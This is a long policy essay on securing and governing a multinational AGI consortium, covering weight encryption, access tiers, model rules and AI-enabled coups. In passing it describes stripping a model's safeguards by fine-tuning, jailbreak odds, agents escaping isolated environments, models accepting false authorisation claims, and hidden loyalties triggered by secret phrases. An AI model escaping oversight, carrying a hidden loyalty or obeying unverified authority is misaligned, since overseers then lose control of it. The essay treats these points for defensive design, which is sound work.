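If the first two holders combine their shares, they see that the line goes from 8 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2. The change is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. The secret is the value at x = 0, which is 8 − 3 = 5. The other two pairs get the same answer. The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a share of 8 fits a secret of 5 with a slope of 3, a secret of 6 with a slope of 2, and every other possible secret with some other slope.

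To require six of the nine holders, the founders would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine, and 11 with a very large prime number. Five holders who pooled their shares would know no more about the key than one holder alone.

If a single official creates the key and hands out the shares, that official knows the whole key, so the founders should use a method that generates it jointly. They must also encrypt every copy of the weights, including those that engineers regularly save during training in case a machine fails. Anyone who obtained one unencrypted backup could use the weights without any of the nine shares. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, including through such forgotten, less secure copies.

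### How many keys to require

Requiring more keys makes it harder for corrupt holders to unlock the weights, but it also raises the risk that an accident or a quarrel will lock everybody out. The table below assumes that each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable at any given time. Both figures are invented.

| Keys required, out of nine | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance that too few are available |
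|---|---|---|
| Three | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| Five | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Six | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| Seven | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| Nine | 0.0000001% | 61% |

With six keys, corrupt holders could unlock the weights about 6 times in 100,000, and the key would be unusable about 0.8% of the time, or three days a year. Five keys would almost eliminate that downtime but make a corrupt unlocking about 14 times as likely. Since the founders can wait three days but cannot recall a stolen model, six is the better choice on these numbers.

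The numbers depend on the holders being independent, which they would not be. If the five founders in the Five Eyes alliance decided together to misuse the model, they would need only one more key, and there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four holders is corrupt. Pressure from the United States could have a similar effect on allies that depend on it for their defence.

The holders could also share a technical weakness. Suppose all nine keep their shares in the same model of secure device, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker has found a way into it. The chance of a corrupt unlocking then rises from 0.006% to about 1%.

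Buying from different suppliers reduces this second risk. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires each link between two secure sites to have two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. The founders could apply the same idea to the key by using three types of device, with three holders for each type. A flaw in one type would then expose only three shares, and an attacker would need flaws in two types to get six shares. However, staff make more mistakes when they have to maintain several systems.

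### Switches that stop the computers

MacAskill gives all the founders' leaders access to the shutdown switches but does not say how many must act together. Suppose each leader independently has a 1% chance each year of wrongly trying to stop the project. If any one of them could stop it alone, the chance of a false stop would be 8.6% a year and about 60% over a decade. If three had to act together, the chance would fall to about 0.008% a year. The voting rules above also require three founders for a short pause, so the same governments could order a pause and enforce it.

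A switch that shuts down the computers by sending a signal fails if soldiers occupy the data centre and cut the cable before the signal arrives. A safer design makes the computers stop unless they receive fresh permission. The founders might issue a permission every seven days, using the same six-of-nine key, and each chip would stop when its last permission expired. Soldiers who cut the cable could then use the computers for at most a week.

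When the system is shut down, the chips should also erase the decrypted weights and their copy of the key, since whoever occupies the building can turn the electricity back on. The founders would keep encrypted copies of the model elsewhere, so six of them could restore it after a false alarm.

Shorter permissions give a thief less time but make an accidental stop more likely. If permissions lasted an hour, a broken undersea cable could shut down a hospital's diagnostic service. The founders could use short permissions for the newest model and much longer ones for the older version that runs essential services.

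### The weights must be decrypted to run

Key sharing protects the weights while they are stored, but the computers must decrypt them to run the model, because methods for calculating on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. If six founders unlocked the weights for an approved purpose, the host government could then enter the building and copy the weights from the machines' memory without needing anybody's key.

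Training exposes the weights for longer. A large run takes months, and the computers update the weights throughout. If the host seized the site near the end of the run, it would get an almost finished model that the founders had never locked.

The model's built-in refusals would not stop the host for long either. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples for less than $0.20.

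RAND includes armed break-ins and military takeovers among its 38 attacks, but its analysis of state attackers is mostly about foreign governments stealing the weights secretly. It warns that protecting the weights is much harder for an organisation based in a country whose intelligence services use state power at home. A consortium has to plan for this harder case, in which the host government controls the police, the power grid and the courts, and does not need to act secretly.

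### Chips that keep the weights from the building's owner

Engineers have a partial answer in confidential computing, which means that a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. It works together with remote attestation, a way for a chip to prove to someone far away what it is and what software it started with. The founders could combine the two as follows:

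1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software has loaded and signs the record with its key.
3. Officials in each founder's capital compare the record with a list of approved software.
4. If at least six approve, they send their shares in a form that only that chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area and encrypts everything that leaves it.

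If this worked perfectly, soldiers who entered the building could use the model until the permission expired but could not copy it, so the founders' loss would be temporary rather than permanent. Attestation would not show whether someone was using the approved software for a good purpose, so the rules on who may use a running model would have to cover that.

The technology was not ready for this in 2025 or 2026. In mid-2024 RAND described confidential computing as a promising next step that was not yet ready for production. Commercial AI chips still had security gaps by March 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor in the server to isolate their memory and check their code. Manufacturers also did not design their chips to resist physical attacks, and a host that seized a data centre would have full physical access to them. Even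 if each operation were safe on its own, an attacker might be able to combine approved operations to leak the weights.

Researchers have proposed ways to close some of these gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the need to trust the host machine's processor. Gomes favours FlexHEG, a proposal for building such checks into the chips. But Gomes lists older chips without these features as an unsolved problem and argues that no single layer of protection is enough. The founders would have to ask for the features early, because they take years to develop and designers must include them before a chip goes into production.

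A consortium that uses secure chips also has to trust their manufacturer. Under the standard that Thiergart and colleagues propose, a chip accepts new firmware (its built-in control software) only if the manufacturer has signed it. This helps protect against hackers, but an American president might order Nvidia, an American company, to sign firmware that turns the protections off. The founders could ask for chips that also require firmware to be signed with the founders' shared key. They could also test a random sample of each delivery. If one chip in a thousand had a hidden fault and the test always detected it, testing 3,000 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty chip. However, a cleverly designed back door might pass the test.

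### Dividing a running model between countries

Another way to guard against seizure is to never keep the whole model in one building. A language model processes each token (a word or part of a word) through many layers in sequence. The founders could keep the first half of the layers in the United States and the second half in Britain, so that soldiers who seized either site would get only half of the model.

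Running a model with its layers split between two distant sites would be slow but possible. A signal in an optical cable takes about 60 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres and back, and it would have to make that round trip for every token. The model could therefore produce at most about 17 tokens, or 12 words, a second in any one conversation, which is faster than most people read. But a model that wrote a million words of reasoning before it answered would need about 22 hours. Training would be much harder to split, because the two sites would have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Half the model would also be useful to anyone who seized it, since training the missing layers might be cheaper than starting again.

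The more serious objection is that the arrangement that best protects the model from its host breaks the best security rules against foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues require each "weight enclave", the isolated set of computers that holds the weights, to sit inside one building with no direct network link to another enclave. They are not sure that anyone can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

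### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted security measures into five levels according to the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security |
| SL2 | Outsiders using common methods, but not insiders | Good password rules; weights on a few monitored systems |
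| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Few people with access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Output limits built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

An AGI consortium would need SL5, because its model would be a top-priority target for every capable state outside it. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at this level as equivalent to 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

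Companies don't publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, although companies are increasingly moving them into data centres. The latest public assessment of the whole industry appears to be Belfield's from 2024, which put every company below SL3. Companies may have improved since then, but OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environments in 2026, which suggests that isolation was still unreliable at one of the leading developers.

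In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, which published the preliminary draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical work involves security engineers from AI companies, and it aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. If AGI arrives before SL5 is achievable, the consortium will have to protect it with weaker security.

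These levels measure protection against theft. A site run by a single government could meet SL5, and its walls and guards would keep out the other founders as effectively as spies. Under the draft standard, the organisation's own security chief certifies the site, and the Task Force questions the value of such a certificate. In a consortium, inspectors from several founders should certify each site and stay there afterwards.

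### What the top level costs

The isolated network is the most expensive requirement commercially. Under the draft standard, the SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, so customers could not use a model on it. A hardware limit also restricts how much data can leave the weight enclave. At 100,000 bytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to copy two terabytes of weights. That rate allows roughly 17,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a research team. But sending five words a second to each of ten million customers would take 300 million bytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy the weights in under two hours.

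The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The calculation suggests that both groups could be right about different projects. A consortium could keep its newest model inside the enclave for research and sell access to an older, less strictly protected one. It would earn less, which might disappoint members who invested for profit.

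Isolation also slows the engineers down. Under the draft standard, they cannot write and test code interactively inside the enclave, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there. If testing and signing took a day, an engineer who needed ten attempts to fix a fault would spend ten working days on what is now an afternoon's work. The secure rooms allow no wireless devices, cameras or video calls, and have windows only where safety rules require them. RAND would not let staff connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault.

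The staff would also have to accept close scrutiny. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and at the top two levels investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. People in more sensitive jobs must report foreign contacts and travel plans, and those at the top level accept restrictions on their work after they leave. The organisation rescreens top-level staff every 13 months. Only they may enter a secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

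RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit was unnecessary or impractical. Most researchers need to run experiments on the model but don't need to copy it, so better software could make this disagreement less important.

A consortium might vet staff better than a company, because governments can search intelligence records that companies cannot see. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are good enough against the most capable states, and they have not settled how to screen people who are not American citizens to the same standard. But whoever grants the clearances also decides who works on the model, and American officials could keep out every Dutch or Korean engineer by calling them security risks. Instead, each founder could vet its own citizens to a common standard,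 and a second founder could check the result. The second check matters because an employer may prefer not to hear about a suspicious colleague, as the Khan leak showed.

The consortium could strengthen the two-person rule in the same way, by requiring the two people to come from different countries. An American engineer who received an illegal order from Washington would then need a Japanese or German colleague to go along with it.

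### One site or several

A single site is easier to guard and better for training. The consortium would need only one set of walls, one vetted workforce and one team of inspectors. If each site had a 2% chance of a successful theft each year, using five sites would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft from 2% to almost 10%. Chips at a single site could also exchange data quickly. With several enclaves, the draft standard would require staff to carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one such exchange a day, but they accept that training across several sites may be infeasible.

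The largest training runs may be difficult to host at a single site. Belfield estimated that the biggest run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Such a site would be impossible to hide, and a missile strike or grid failure could stop the whole project.

Most importantly, a single site gives its host control of both the model weights and the computers. MacAskill's plan to spread the computers across several sites suggests that he worries about this more than about the extra risk of theft that comes with more sites.

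The founders would have little choice but to train the model in one place, but they could keep encrypted copies in several other countries and run the public service from several countries, on an older model. The training site would then be the weak point. The American government could take over a site in Texas with federal agents, but it would have to send troops across a border to take over one in Canada. However, the United States might refuse to train its most valuable technology abroad, and a smaller host country would be easier to bully. A compromise would be to build two training sites, one in the United States and one elsewhere, and alternate training runs between them.

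None of this would stop a host from training another model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind an AI system are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. The founders cannot protect this knowledge with a shared key. If the chips in a seized data centre erased the weights, the host would still have the building and perhaps many of the engineers. If it could get the chips working again, it would still have to repeat months of training, which would give the other founders time to respond.

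## Deciding who may use the system and for what

Someone who cannot steal the weights may still be able to open an account, and the member governments will have accounts from the start. The founders therefore have to decide how users will access the model, what each kind of user may do with it, and which requests it must refuse no matter who makes them.

### A central service or a licensed body in each country

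The founders could choose either of the two delivery routes that Belfield considers. One is a central service for all member countries. The other is a licensed company or public agency in each country, with its own copy of the weights.

A central service is easier to monitor than several separate ones. Suppose a man who wants to sabotage a power grid splits the job into nine questions that each look harmless. A single operator could notice that the same customer had asked them all. If nine licensed bodies ran separate services, he could put one question to each, and nobody would see the pattern unless the bodies shared their records. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring, which follows high-risk users across several conversations.

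Licensing also creates more copies to steal. If each location again had a 2% chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft a year across the training site and nine licensed bodies would be about 18%. The real figure could be higher, because a small agency would probably be easier to steal from than the training site.

Belfield notes that running the model in several countries would shorten delays. A signal takes about 0.16 seconds to travel through optical cable from Sydney to Washington and back, roughly 16,000 kilometres each way. A person waiting for an answer would hardly notice, but an AI agent that made 10,000 requests one after another would lose 27 minutes. The consortium could avoid this by running its own computers in Australia, without licensing anyone else to run the model.

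National independence is a better argument for licensing. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. To be sure of complying, it shut off both models for every customer, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

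If a consortium ran its only service from the United States, a similar order could cut off hospitals in the eight other founding countries in one evening. It could also lock Dutch and Korean engineers out of a model they had helped build. A licensed body with its own copy of the weights could keep operating. A site abroad run by the consortium could also keep operating, because the other eight founders would hold more than the six keys needed to keep it running.

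Belfield's comparison of licensed bodies to power stations that receive enriched uranium has another weakness besides the difficulty of detecting copies. In power-station fuel, usually less than 5% of the uranium is the type that splits easily. A bomb needs about 90%, so a thief would need an enrichment plant to make one from the fuel. A licensed body would receive the finished model, and its staff could remove the model's refusals for very little money.

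The closest equivalent of reactor fuel would be a weaker model trained without the most dangerous knowledge. The consortium could license that model and offer the newest one only through its own service, run from several countries. Members could not modify the newest model, but an order from one government would not leave them without any model.

### Four levels of access

A service can give different abilities to different people. The following scheme has four tiers.

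| Tier | Identity checks | Blocked uses | Logging | Who approves exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Verified phone number and payment method | Weapons, cyberattacks, risky biology, tracking people | Records for 30 days, with automatic checks | Nobody; the user must apply to the professional tier |
| Vetted professionals | Official identity document, employer's confirmation, physical security key | Anything risky outside the approved project | Full records for a year | Two reviewers from different countries |
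| Member governments | Named officials in a named department, on official devices | The founders' list of forbidden uses, and tasks outside the department's approval | Full records, which the government stores but cannot secretly alter | Six founders for new types of task; nobody for forbidden uses |
| Internal researchers | Background checks by two founders' governments | Work outside the assigned experiment | Every request and answer, in records that the researchers cannot edit | The head of safety and an inspector from another country |

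A virologist developing a vaccine would begin in the public tier, where the system would refuse to answer her questions about how a virus could spread more easily. After checking her identity and her laboratory, two reviewers could unlock the answers her project needs, but she would still get no help with cyberattacks.

Identity checks matter mainly because refusals sometimes fail. In its own tests, OpenAI tried to trick its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and it refused 91.5% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 23% chance of getting through within three attempts and an almost 99% chance within fifty. Closing the attacker's account after three attempts would help a great deal, but only if an identity check stopped him from opening another. These odds are only illustrative, because OpenAI's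 other filters stop some of the answers the model would give, and attackers learn from their failures.

The consortium also needs people to review the filters' false alarms. If ten million customers each sent 20 requests a day, and the filters wrongly flagged one harmless request in 10,000, reviewers would face 20,000 false alarms daily. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about 210 people. If the filters were wrong ten times as often, the consortium would need about 2,100 reviewers, and they would read many more innocent people's conversations.

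Governments will object to foreigners reading their requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a possible compromise that the company is developing, in which automatic monitoring checks requests and answers that stay in the customer's own storage. A ministry that kept its own records this way could also delete them, so the consortium should receive a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that does not reveal the contents. If officials later altered or removed a record, inspectors would find that the stored records no longer matched the codes.

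The internal researchers need close supervision, even though they pass the strictest checks, because some of their work involves versions of the model with no safeguards. Anthropic makes such versions for testing and also lets outside evaluators test versions that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The consortium should assign access to these versions by job rather than nationality. Otherwise, an order like the one in June could leave only one country's engineers working on the model.

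### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide access

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced functions to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

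By November, OpenAI had three levels of access for cybersecurity work. Ordinary customers got Astra with its standard refusals. Approved security teams in the Daybreak Blue tier got fewer refusals on several other models. Only organisations with a separate approval, Daybreak Red, got fewer refusals on Astra, for work such as breaking into a system at its owner's request. In September OpenAI had promised to give Blue customers Astra's advanced functions after the first testers had them, and it was still working on this in November.

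According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation that wants access must pass a business check, and OpenAI then approves particular users and projects. The extra abilities stay off until an administrator turns them on. Customers promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. The consortium could check ownership by asking the applicant to place a random code on the system, although someone who had already broken in could do that too.

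These customers may not resell their access. However, a separate OpenAI partner programme lets security companies build the models into products and services for their own clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. This brings in more defenders but puts another company between the developer and the user. A consortium that allows such partnerships should require partners to identify their clients and close client accounts on request.

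Anthropic offers one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with identical weights (*System Card*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose extra safeguards block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations.

Using the same weights for both versions is cheaper than training two models, and the developer can change the filters quickly. However, one wrong setting could give the public the less restricted version, and anyone who stole the weights would get everything the model can do. The public version need not be much worse at ordinary work. Anthropic, which sells both products, reports that on one test of scientific research tasks the later Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

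The US government and US organisations have tended to get these abilities first. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to certain US organisations, and tbreak reported that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government before extending access abroad. The F-35 programme, Belfield's model for an allied project, also gives the United States first access and ranks its partners partly by their financial contributions.

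An AGI consortium should not copy this for cyber abilities. If American agencies received a new model two months before Dutch ones, they could repair American software and spend the rest of the time looking for flaws in Dutch systems. All the founders should get such a model on the same day.

### What the model specification should forbid

The model specification sets out how the model should behave, including whom it should obey and what it should refuse. Developers make a model follow such a document mainly through training. Anthropic, for example, fine-tunes its models towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Filters outside the model catch some of the cases where training fails.

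A rule against serving one country needs careful wording, because much legitimate work does serve one country. The French tax office needs a model that helps France to collect French taxes. The founders want to prevent something else, such as a model that secretly favours France when a German company asks it for advice, or one that obeys the director when he tells it to ignore the board. The specification could include these rules:

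- The model follows instructions according to the role that the consortium has given an account, and never because of a person's name, rank or nationality.
- It gives equally good answers to users in the same tier, whichever country they come from.
- It never hides its instructions from the consortium's inspectors.
- It refuses to help anyone, including the director or a head of government, to cancel an election, defy a court or get round the consortium's votes.

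The model cannot verify from a message that the board has approved an exception. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5, another of its models, to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A director could exploit this by falsely typing that the board had voted to let him see another government's requests. Approvals should therefore come through the account system, after enough founders have signed them cryptographically, and the model should ignore any that appear only in a conversation.

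In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, fundamental aspects of the specification need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. People could disagree about which aspects are fundamental. Replacing "the user's government" with "the host government" in one sentence could change which government's police the model helps. The company that trains the model should therefore send every proposed change to all the founders 14 days in advance, and any three founders should be able to require a full vote.

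Staff would sometimes have to block a newly discovered danger the same day. They could add a refusal immediately if it applied to everyone in a tier, but it would expire after 30 days unless the founders approved it. A refusal aimed at one country or person should always need the full vote, because otherwise staff could cut off a government and call it a safety measure.

The host government may also try to influence the model without a vote. When the United States relaxed its restrictions on Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In a consortium, the other members would want to know what such work had changed. The treaty should require the developer to tell all the founders about any private government request to change the model.

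### Checking the model that people use

Publishing the specification would let outsiders read the rules, but they would also need to know that the model follows them. The first step is to confirm that the service is running the approved model. If the chips can prove which software they have loaded, inspectors can compare its fingerprint with that of the version the founders approved. They should check the filters and standing instructions as well as the weights, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards.

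Testers must then check how the approved model behaves. They should use ordinary accounts, so that the service cannot recognise them and treat them differently. To look for favouritism, they could send the same requests from accounts in different countries. Suppose the model refuses 5% of the Canadian requests and 8% of the Korean ones. The testers would need about 1,050 requests from each country for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if they accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. Covering all nine founders would take about 9,500 requests, which a program could send in a day.

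Counting refusals would not reveal a model that answered everyone but gave Koreans slightly worse business advice. Experts would have to compare answers without knowing which country had received them. Testers could also miss a hidden loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase. If the phrase were four words chosen at random from a list of 2,000, they would need about eight trillion guesses on average to find it. Inspectors would have a better chance of discovering the loyalty by watching how the developer trained the model.

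### When a member wants surveillance or weapons

Suppose that after a terrorist attack, a member country's interior ministry asks to use the model to search the phones of six suspects, identify everyone at a banned demonstration from street camera footage, and let armed drones on the border choose and attack people by themselves. The country's parliament has passed an emergency law that permits all three uses, but several other members object.

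If the consortium allowed every lawful use, a government that controls its parliament could legalise the uses it wants, and the consortium would have to agree to them. If every member had a veto, the police might wait months for approval to search a suspect's phone. MacAskill's voting rule would presumably treat such requests as ordinary decisions, so the United States could approve its own requests and reject everyone else's.

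The founders could settle many of these arguments before anyone makes a request, by sorting the possible uses into groups.

| Use by a member government | Rule |
|---|---|
| Translation, medical care, moving supplies, repairing its own software | Allowed, with records |
| Searching named suspects' data with a court's permission, analysing satellite images | Allowed if six founders have approved this type of task for every member |
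| Tracking people without individual suspicion, weapons that attack people without a human decision, cyberattacks on other countries | Forbidden |

Under these rules, the ministry could search the six phones if a court agreed and the founders had already approved that type of task. It would get no help with the demonstration or the drones, whatever its parliament had decided. Approving types of task also stops the members from giving a power to American police and denying it to German police.

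The ministry could fairly object that foreigners were overruling its country's voters. The other members could reply that the ministry remained free to use its own tools, and that they were only refusing to supply a jointly owned one. This reply is much weaker if the consortium has banned every comparable system, because the ministry then has no real alternative. Founders who want a monopoly should therefore keep the list of forbidden uses short, and limit it to those that could help a government attack others or keep itself in power.

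A government could also disguise a forbidden task. It might ask the model to count the people in a crowd for safety reasons, then use older software to match the same footage to passport photographs. Inspectors could check whether each request fitted an approved task, but they would not see what officials did with the answers. Contractors would need monitoring too, because a ministry could hire a company that has its own account. The rules should therefore apply to whoever will use the answer as well as whoever sends the request.

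### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a conflict of this kind in 2026. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department's request does not show that it planned either use.

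The negotiations failed. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government under one of the laws. She found that the designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). She left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). But the government could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

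Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the other law. The court heard that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a refusal during an operation might cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that the law could apply to a supplier without hostile intentions, but the dissenting judge disagreed. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

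The majority's reasoning could affect a consortium even if nobody could alter the model after delivery. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations. A future Secretary of War might therefore argue that the consortium's specification made its model a supply-chain risk, and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. When Congress approves the treaty, it should state that the agreed limits on use are not grounds for such a ban.

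The department's worry about refusals is reasonable, whether or not the ban was. An ambulance helicopter crew using the model to plan a route under fire could die if the model stopped helping halfway. The founders should agree on permitted military tasks in advance, let the armed forces test the model on them, and keep the same version in service throughout an operation. But an army could not safely rely in combat on a model that stops working unless six governments renew its permission every week, which is another reason to keep the newest model out of combat.

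The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, but a consortium's members could not if it had a monopoly, so the consortium's refusals would have more effect. The monopoly would also give a government more reason to seize the system than to look for another one.

### Broad access or restricted access

OpenAI argues that defenders need wide access to models with fewer safeguards to speed up their work, though it accepts that these models carry additional risks. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its programme for cyberdefenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The programme still leaves out most of the hospitals, town councils and volunteer programmers whose software attackers could target.

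Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to services that nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is good evidence that office workers get round inconvenient bans, but we can infer little from it about whether a terrorist could find an equally capable model elsewhere. That depends mainly on how far open models lag behind the consortium's.

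Gomes also expects restriction to do less damage when people have a legal alternative, such as a monitored service at a subsidised price. A cheap public tier of this kind would keep most ordinary users where the consortium could see misuse, but it would not attract people trying to avoid supervision.

Broad access alone does not stop a few people from controlling the system, because they can withdraw it. Anthropic's customers, for example, had access to Fable 5 until one government and one company took it away. To prevent such control, members need either a guarantee that service will continue or computers they can run without the host's consent.

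The case for restricting access is clearest in biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Suppose one person in a million would try. About 100 of 100 million public users would do so, but a group of 10,000 vetted scientists would have only a 1% chance of including even one such person, assuming the vetting caught nobody. Scientists are not a random sample, and one with bad intentions would be more skilled than most. Still, keeping the group small prevents much of the danger even without vetting.

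Cybersecurity is different, because each additional defender can repair software that others use. The consortium can also give many people the benefit of a dangerous ability without giving them direct control of it. For example, Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model, but every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan their software for flaws and suggest repairs. Anthropic also lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code, but blocks other cyber work it considers too risky.

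This does not completely separate defence from attack, since a criminal can scan published code as easily as its developers can. The consortium could give developers of widely used software a new model's scanning tool 30 days before the public gets it, and pay for repairs that volunteers cannot afford to make.

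## Overseeing staff and leaders

Access rules restrain customers and ministries only if the consortium's own staff apply them. A director could tell an engineer to turn off logging, or to give an account powers that no access tier allows. The engineer can refuse, resign or report the order, and societies have long relied on people doing so to limit bad leaders. AI could soon do the engineer's job, and it might follow such orders without objecting.

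### How AI could replace the people who refuse

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that advanced AI could end this dependence. Their argument has five steps:

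1. AI becomes better than the best human experts at the skills that help someone seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.
2. Competition pushes AI developers and armed forces to replace people with AI, and governments do the same to save money or gain control.
3. Leaders influence whom the replacements obey, and some make them loyal to themselves.
4. Few outsiders have AI of similar ability, so they struggle to detect or resist what the leaders do.
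5. A small group, or even one person, can then take over a country without persuading many others to help.

A plot with fewer participants has fewer people who might expose it. If each participant had an independent 2% chance of exposing it, a plot that needed 200 people would have a 98% chance of exposure, and one that needed three would have a 6% chance. The 2% figure is made up, and real plotters influence each other, but replacing 197 of them with AI would clearly help the other three avoid exposure.

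AI could supply far more workers than that. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates of how many a human brain performs range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a second. AI that matched the brain's efficiency would give the company between a million and ten billion digital workers.

Leaders may introduce such AI without planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

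### When a model's loyalty is hidden

A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve everyone but works for one person when it matters. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a simple back door, which makes a model misbehave in a few preset situations. A model with a hidden loyalty would pursue its owner's interests flexibly, even in situations the owner had not foreseen.

Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their aims, but Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover. At that time, giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would also have taken a lot of technical work, which other staff would probably have noticed. Davidson and colleagues expect both obstacles to shrink once AI does most AI research. A leader could then assign the work to AI alone, and each generation of secretly loyal models could help build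 the next.

In one invented scenario, Nathan Reeves, the head of an American AGI project, replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. The army buys them, and when the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves uses them to take over. His motive is plausible, though the story is not evidence that this will happen. A director who sincerely believed he was preventing a war could be harder to stop than one who wanted money, because some of his staff might agree with him.

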